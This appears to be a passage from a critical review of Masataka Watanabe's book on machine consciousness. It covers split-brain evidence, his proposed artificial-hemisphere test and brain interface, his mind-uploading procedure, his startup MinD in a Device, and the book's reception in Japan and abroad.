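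Some evidence about what normally passes between the hemispheres makes the rival explanation easier to believe. A study reviewed in eLife, *Parallel Wires*, found that fibres in the human corpus callosum carry information from the left and right sides of the visual field in separate streams. A healthy person's left hemisphere therefore seems to receive signals about the left side that remain identifiable as coming from that side. It might use them to produce an experience of the left side, though binocular rivalry shows that a brain can receive visual information without experiencing it.

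### One mind or two

In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) questioned the findings Watanabe starts from. They tested two patients with a completely cut corpus callosum and confirmed that the patients could not compare pictures across the midline. But the patients were fully aware of things appearing anywhere in the visual field and could answer with either hand. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not.

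Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres might be giving each other cues. A slight movement of the eyes or face, caused by the hemisphere that saw the object, could signal to the other hemisphere where the object was. If so, two minds could behave like one. Pinto and colleagues objected that there was no substantial evidence for this explanation.

People from both sides then wrote the 2020 review together. Besides cueing, de Haan and colleagues consider connections below the cortex that surgeons leave intact, and the partial control each hemisphere has over the arm on its own side. They agree that the evidence can't yet show whether a split brain contains one conscious subject or two. They suggest an experiment in which a patient chooses among four options by imagining something different for each, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the patient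 has two independent minds, the two readings should often differ.

If Pinto and colleagues are right, one subject could see both halves of the visual field even when the hemispheres barely communicate, which undermines Watanabe's master-master premise. Sperry's interpretation wouldn't be enough to establish the premise either, because the operation might create a second consciousness where there had been only one. Integrated information theory implies that an intact brain forms a single conscious system and that cutting most of the links between its halves leaves two. A supporter of that theory could therefore accept everything Sperry reported and still reject the premise.

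Watanabe told Research Features that people with intact brains are not far from the split-brain condition. Some experiments point that way. When people track several moving objects, each hemisphere independently follows those in its own half of the visual field, although the person sees them all in a single scene. This is good evidence that the hemispheres process information separately, but the premise is about experience.

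Recent work shows how little connection the brain's hemispheres need to share information. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum to a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. The tests included counting fingers held up at the edge of vision, naming objects by touch and pointing to the spot on one hand that matched a touch on the other. The researchers expected BT to succeed only on the visual tests, because the remaining fibres mainly join visual areas. The other three patients showed signs of disconnection, but BT showed none on any test.

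BT was a single patient, and he had more time to adapt than the others. He was first tested almost six years after surgery, while they were first tested between six months and about three years after. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports scans of patients from a recent group that also point to full integration through a small remnant of the corpus callosum. Christof Koch has presented partly and completely split brains as evidence for integrated information theory, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The results can't establish whether BT's hemispheres share one experience or just share information very well, but they are encouraging for anyone who has to build an artificial link.

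### Schneider's chip test and the meaning of a failure

In 2019 the philosopher Susan Schneider also proposed testing a machine through a person's own experience. In her chip test, surgeons gradually replace parts of a person's brain with chips, and the person checks whether their experience changes. The chips can support consciousness if the experience stays as vivid as before, but can't do so adequately if it fades.

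Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object that the test has an "audience problem" because it would convince only people who don't share the doubts that made it necessary. Someone who doubts that chips can be conscious should also doubt the result. As in Chalmers's thought experiment, the test subject would report that all is well as long as the chips sent the right signals, whether or not there was any experience in them.

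Watanabe's test is better in that the hemisphere making the judgement is still biological, and the person can compare the machine's half of the scene with a half they know to be normal. But the signals that shape the judgement still come from the machine, so much of the objection applies here too. Koch, who thinks a simulation on a conventional computer can't be conscious, would have no reason to change his mind if the person reported seeing a cup.

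A failed test would be even harder to interpret, and no single failure could refute a proposed law of consciousness. The law might be wrong, but the builders might also have implemented it badly, the nerve fibres might not have attached, or the machine might be sending signals the brain can't use. The machine could also be conscious without its experience merging with the person's, like the second mind that Sperry saw in a split brain.

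Trying the interface first between two biological hemispheres could eliminate some of these possibilities. In 2014 Watanabe suggested cutting the fibres between an animal's hemispheres, replacing them with an artificial connection and seeing whether the animal could match objects on the left with objects on the right. He wanted to test whether the matching would fail if he filtered out the irregular fluctuations that he then identified with consciousness. Even without that hypothesis, successful matching would show that the interface works, so a later failure with a machine would count more heavily against the machine. However, matching would prove only that information had crossed.

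### The interface

In the English edition's design, surgeons would cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles, the anterior and posterior commissures, and insert a flat chip with electrodes on both sides. The cut fibres would grow onto a coating of biological tissue, which would attach them firmly to the electrodes. The chip could then read from and write to each fibre separately.

Watanabe prefers this to pushing electrodes into the grey matter, where the cell bodies of neurons lie, because of a 2009 experiment by Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid. They passed small currents through an electrode in the visual cortex of animals and watched which neurons responded. The current activated scattered neurons, some of them far away, rather than a compact group around the tip, apparently by exciting fibres that passed nearby. An engineer therefore can't use such an electrode to write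 a detailed picture into the brain, because that would require choosing which cells to activate.

Fibres in a cut bundle offer much finer control, because each one already leads to particular neurons. The University of Tokyo page for Watanabe's laboratory describes his design as probably the only plausible way for a brain to communicate sufficiently with an artificial device. That seems too strong, because the 2009 result concerns electrical stimulation, whereas other methods, such as optogenetics, can target chosen types of neuron. Using these methods in people has its own obstacles, including the need to add a gene.

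The corpus callosum has roughly 200 million fibres in a cross-section of about six square centimetres. Each fibre therefore has around three square micrometres, so electrodes serving all of them would have to sit less than two micrometres apart. Chip makers can produce much smaller features, but reconnecting the fibres would be harder. Cut fibres in an adult brain normally regrow very poorly, and there is no reason to expect that each would find its old position, so the machine would have to learn what every fibre carried. BT's case suggests that a fraction of the fibres might be enough, though even a tenth would mean 20 million channels. A volunteer whose brain had been healthy would have a split brain until the connection worked.

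### Building the other hemisphere

Watanabe's later plan requires copying a dead person's brain wiring. Technicians would cut the brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and stack the images to trace how the neurons connect. The resulting map would be the starting point for a spiking neural network, an artificial network whose units send brief pulses as biological neurons do.

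The images show which neurons connect but not exactly how strong the connections are, so training would have to set the strengths. For the visual system, Watanabe suggests showing the network a lifetime's worth of video and adjusting the strengths until it performs its task well. If the working hypothesis is that consciousness comes from a generative model, the task could be to predict or reconstruct its visual input. The builders would then check whether the network recognises objects and whether its activity resembles a mammal's before connecting it to a brain.

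The two fruit-fly studies that the University of Tokyo lists for 2025 try this approach on a small scale. The autoencoder reproduced the direction preferences of T4 and T5, the cells a fly uses to detect movement. This is a promising sign that wiring and a general task such as reconstruction can together recover something the real brain does.

Getting from there to a human brain is an enormous step, because a fruit fly's brain has only about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has tens of billions, with more than 100 trillion connections, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Watanabe expects the finished network to have what he calls a neutral consciousness, which belongs to nobody in particular. This is doubtful if the wiring preserves some of the dead person's memories, since training on video might not erase them.

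### From the test to mind uploading

The same equipment would allow mind uploading, which means moving a person's consciousness and memories into a machine. As Watanabe describes it, engineers would first prepare the neutral device, then connect it to a living brain so that the two share one consciousness, and finally transfer the person's memories gradually.

The transfer relies on the shared consciousness. When the person remembers something, naturally or because a small current has triggered the memory, the machine recalls it too and then stores it by a process like the brain's. In the full version, each biological hemisphere has an artificial partner on the opposite side. When the biological hemispheres die, the two artificial ones continue and engineers join them.

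Watanabe contrasts this with scanning a brain after death and simulating it. He argues that the original person would not live on in that case, however good the simulation was. He says his own procedure has no point of death. Cutting the corpus callosum doesn't kill the patient, and both resulting streams of consciousness continue seamlessly from the original. Shutting down the biological hemispheres would supposedly be the same kind of separation.

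The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* follows a patient, C, through the procedure. The separation leaves two conscious beings, each half biological and half artificial. Once engineers disconnect the artificial halves and join them to each other, there are three conscious beings, one in each biological hemisphere and one in the new artificial brain. They can't all be C, because then they would be the same being, and one could not die while another lived. If C is a human organism, C dies with the body. The centre compares the procedure to an early embryo dividing into identical twins, which also leaves it unclear whether the original survives.

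Wang's *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* raises a more general objection that if an upload is conscious, its consciousness belongs to it and not to the person who was uploaded. Watanabe has a better answer to this than advocates of scanning do, because the person and the machine would share a single experience for a period, and it would not be obvious which parts belonged to whom.

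The philosopher Derek Parfit offers some support in a University of Notre Dame text on identity. He held that he could survive with only half his brain, because people have survived losing the use of one hemisphere. If the artificial half were conscious and had the person's memories, the person might similarly survive losing the biological half. The Oxford Uehiro Centre also suggests that strict identity may not be what matters. C might reasonably care more about whether someone continues with C's memories, preferences and ways of thinking.

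But the comparison with split-brain surgery fails at the last step, because both hemispheres survive that operation, whereas here the biological ones die. According to the master-master premise, each biological hemisphere has been producing its own stream of experience, which ends when it dies. Watanabe's test depends on that premise, which also makes it hard to say that nobody has died, even if the artificial hemispheres remember being the person.

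## How the book was read in Japan and abroad

The book has drawn more attention for its discussion of mind uploading than for its experiments or its theory of consciousness. In Japan, the idea of mind uploading led to a company and a publicly funded ethics project. Abroad, the book has mostly reached people through interviews and promotional articles, and no academic review of the English edition has been found.

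### Readers in Japan

Chuokoron-Shinsha published the original in November 2017 as number 2460 in its Chuko Shinsho series, according to Hitotsubashi University's library catalogue. Japanese publishers use series like this for small, cheap paperbacks in which specialists explain their subject to the general public. Watanabe was therefore writing for a much larger audience than an academic press would have reached.

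In its description of the English edition, Springer calls the original "a best-seller in popular neuroscience". Springer was trying to sell the translation and gives no sales figures, and a book can lead such a narrow category without selling many copies. The three more books Watanabe published in Japan in 2024 and 2025 are better evidence that the original found readers, since publishers presumably expected them to sell, but they don't show how many people bought the original.

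Japanese reviewers' opinions are harder to establish. MinD in a Device, the company Watanabe co-founded, told investors in 2019 that the book had "received high praise", but didn't name anyone who had praised it or mention any criticism.

### MinD in a Device

Watanabe and Tsubasa Nakamura founded the company on 28 December 2018, thirteen months after the book came out. Nakamura, the chief executive, had studied science and engineering at Keio University and managed projects at Toyota. He had become convinced that interfaces between human consciousness and machines would be the basis of a future industry. Watanabe kept his university post and became technical adviser.

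In March 2019 the company announced that it was raising its first outside money by selling new shares to chosen investors, but it did not disclose the amount. It named one investor, Tomy Kamada, who had co-founded the software company ACCESS and backed many technology startups. Kamada also joined the board, and Yutaka Matsuo, a prominent AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, was to help the company. It planned to spend the money on hiring machine-learning engineers and finding business partners, and said it was already working with Fujitsu and Nagoya University.

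The company's stated goal was to upload human consciousness within 20 years, but it needed something to sell much sooner. It chose to develop AI based on the generative model, with medical imaging as its main example. An experienced doctor reading a scan draws on knowledge that isn't in the image, such as how a disease develops and how the scanner turns tissue into an image. The company wanted to build both kinds of knowledge into its software. Such a program could assume a particular lesion, predict how the scan should look, and revise the assumption if the real scan differed. The company also hoped to sell its AI for self-driving vehicles, smart cities and aerospace.

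This was a sensible use of the idea, but it could not have tested Watanabe's theory. A hospital would judge the software by its diagnoses, and Watanabe holds that behaviour can't show whether a machine has experience.

The plan also raised an ethical problem that the announcement did not address. The company stated that a machine running a generative model could have a neutral consciousness, belonging to no particular person. It planned to convert its AI into a spiking neural network later, but only because it considered this essential for connecting the machine to a brain. Under the company's theory, the diagnostic software might already have been conscious when hospitals started using it, years before anyone could check.

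Springer was still citing the company in 2022 as a sign of the book's influence, but the company does not seem to have announced a finished product or another round of funding. Meanwhile, generative AI became a huge industry, mostly through systems that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and images, without the explicit knowledge of causes that the company wanted to build in.

The 20-year target has also moved. The forecasts below come from the company and from Watanabe.

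| Forecast | What was to be ready | Time allowed | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinD in a Device, 2019 | Uploading of a human consciousness | 20 years | 2039 |
| Title of Watanabe's lecture in Okinawa, 2020 | Uploading of a human consciousness | 20 years | 2040 |
| Interview with Tada, 2022 | The brain-machine interface | 20 years | 2042 |
| Interview with Research Features | The hardware, including the interface | "a decade or so" | Early 2030s |

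In 2019 the company allowed 20 years for the whole project. In 2022 Watanabe hoped to have the interface alone in 20 years. He gave Research Features a more optimistic forecast, but it depended on the interface going well and on using a simulated network as the machine. He gave no date for tuning that network, which he considered the hardest part.

Almost eight of the original 20 years have passed. The most relevant results from Watanabe's laboratory are the two simulations based on the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system. The newest journal papers on the University of Tokyo's list of its work are the 2024 study of brightness illusions in mice and a 2026 study of how brain activity and arousal relate to the start and vigour of rats' actions, and neither tests the interface. A breakthrough elsewhere could help, but nothing the laboratory has published makes 2039 look realistic.

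### The response of philosophers

Japanese philosophers have included Watanabe in their journals and research programmes. In March 2025, *Kagaku Tetsugaku*, the journal of the Philosophy of Science Society of Japan, published a special feature on the science and ethics of consciousness that included an eight-page invited article by Watanabe on building conscious machines. The article's Japanese subtitle refers to "the Nobel Prize that Shun'ichi Amari missed". Amari is a Japanese mathematician whose 1970s work on neural networks anticipated some of the research for which John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

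The invitation shows that the journal's editors thought Watanabe's proposal worth discussing, but it isn't an assessment of the book, since he was making his own case.

Uploading has a larger place in a research programme that the Japanese government is funding from 2024 to 2026. As Ota explains in *Dystopia Ethics*, an outline of the programme, its purpose is to examine technologies that could blur the boundaries of the self while they are still being conceived or developed. Koji Ota, a philosopher at the University of Tsukuba, leads the programme, which has four groups:

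- Ota's own group studies direct communication between brains, and what he calls "subject melting", in which people can no longer clearly separate their own thoughts from someone else's.
- Tsutomu Sawai's group at Hiroshima University studies the ethics of growing human tissue, including models of embryos.
- Watanabe's group studies uploading.
- Yasuo Deguchi's group at Kyoto University is developing an alternative to the modern idea of the self as an independent individual with free will. One of its main ideas is "Self-as-We", a self that is collective from the start.

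The uploading project is therefore part of Dystopia Ethics. Ota's and Deguchi's topics are also relevant to Watanabe's proposal. Someone who shared one stream of experience with a machine might have trouble telling which thoughts were their own, but this might be less threatening than it sounds if a self can be collective.

Despite its title, the programme does more than warn against these technologies. Ota argues that technology has always shaped what people do, think and feel, and that the idea of a fully independent self hides this. He wants a conception of the self that would let people use technology to change their bodies and minds and still be free. He thinks philosophers must first work out how the technologies could do harm.

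Watanabe's group has a narrower task. It will take his uploading procedure and its result as he describes them and ask what they would mean for society, given the questions they raise about whether the self or consciousness remains the same and continues. The group's grant record in KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research, describes the method as feasible.

An ethics project can reasonably assume that a technology works, because otherwise there would be little to discuss. But the record also assumes part of the answer by describing a single consciousness that first spans a biological and a mechanical hemisphere and then passes into one hemisphere alone. If that description is right, the person survives, although Watanabe's own master-master premise counts against the description. It would help if someone other than the procedure's inventor pressed that objection, and the philosophers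 in the other groups are well placed to do so.

Watanabe also wrote *Ishiki wa doko kara yatte kuru no ka* ("Where does consciousness come from?") with Yukihiro Nobuhara, a specialist in the philosophy of mind, who is the first-named author. Hayakawa published it in 2025.

### Watanabe's later books

Watanabe's other two recent books are *Ishiki no nōkagaku* ("The brain science of consciousness", 2024) and *Ishiki no fushigi* ("The mystery of consciousness", Chikuma Shobo, 2025). His article in *Kagaku Tetsugaku*, from the same period, shows what he had kept and changed since 2017. He kept both the argument from natural laws and the test.

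The main change is how Watanabe would build the machine. In 2019 the company planned to design an AI around the generative model, then convert it into a spiking network. By 2024 he wanted to start with the wiring of a dead person's brain and train the network to reproduce the brain's activity. In his summary of the article, he located consciousness in "neural dynamics", the way neural activity unfolds over time, and did not mention the generative model. He may still believe in it, but the new plan depends on it much less because the builders would be copying a system that is known to produce consciousness.

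An earlier article suggests he hadn't entirely given up his old interest in fluctuations either. In August 2021 he wrote about free will for *Gendai Shisō*, a Japanese magazine of philosophy and criticism. Judging by its title, the article considers how quantum fluctuations could help maximise long-term gains, and treats the conscious and the unconscious as two sides of the same thing.

### Readers abroad

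A RIKEN profile of Watanabe lists a Chinese edition of the original from Peking University Press. Springer publishes the English edition in its Frontiers Collection and promotes it as offering "a novel and credible pathway to mind-uploading".

Scientists have not examined that pathway as closely as Watanabe's experiment on V1, which other groups had followed up and criticised within three years. Popular books don't normally get that kind of scrutiny. But the book is where Watanabe explains the test and the interface at length, so the lack of reviews has left his most ambitious claims the least examined.

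Much of the English-language publicity is not independent. The University of Tokyo page for Watanabe's laboratory links to the piece in Research Features and calls it "a commercial article". The piece's introduction says Watanabe believes uploading is imminent, but it later stresses that his work is still theoretical. ResearchPod's *Are we on the verge of uploading human consciousness?* is a podcast version of the same piece, and its introduction repeats the optimistic claim without the qualification. Watanabe wrote the 2023 article on AI consciousness for the website Open Access Government. All three are useful for learning what he thinks, but they aren't independent assessments of his ideas.

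The *Dragon Ball* interview came out in July 2022, two months after the English edition, and reached a different audience. Tada, a freelance writer who had grown up with the series, wanted to know whether people could become immortal like Dr. Gero, a scientist in the story who turns himself into an android. Tada admitted he couldn't understand what Watanabe meant by subjective experience, despite trying hard. Watanabe then had him try binocular rivalry, which surprised him.

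Tada also asked what it would be like to have a mechanised brain. Watanabe said an uploaded person could live in any virtual world or take part in ordinary society through an avatar. He would prefer to become a small box and travel into deep space, using very little energy and without artificial hibernation. He also warned that even a slight mistake in copying a brain could produce an evil consciousness, and thought conscious machines should have to follow rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Tada did not ask whether the uploaded person would be the same person as the original.

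The Oxford Uehiro Centre's essay on brain twinning is the most searching outside response in English to Watanabe's procedure, though it is about personal identity and does not cover whether the machine would be conscious.
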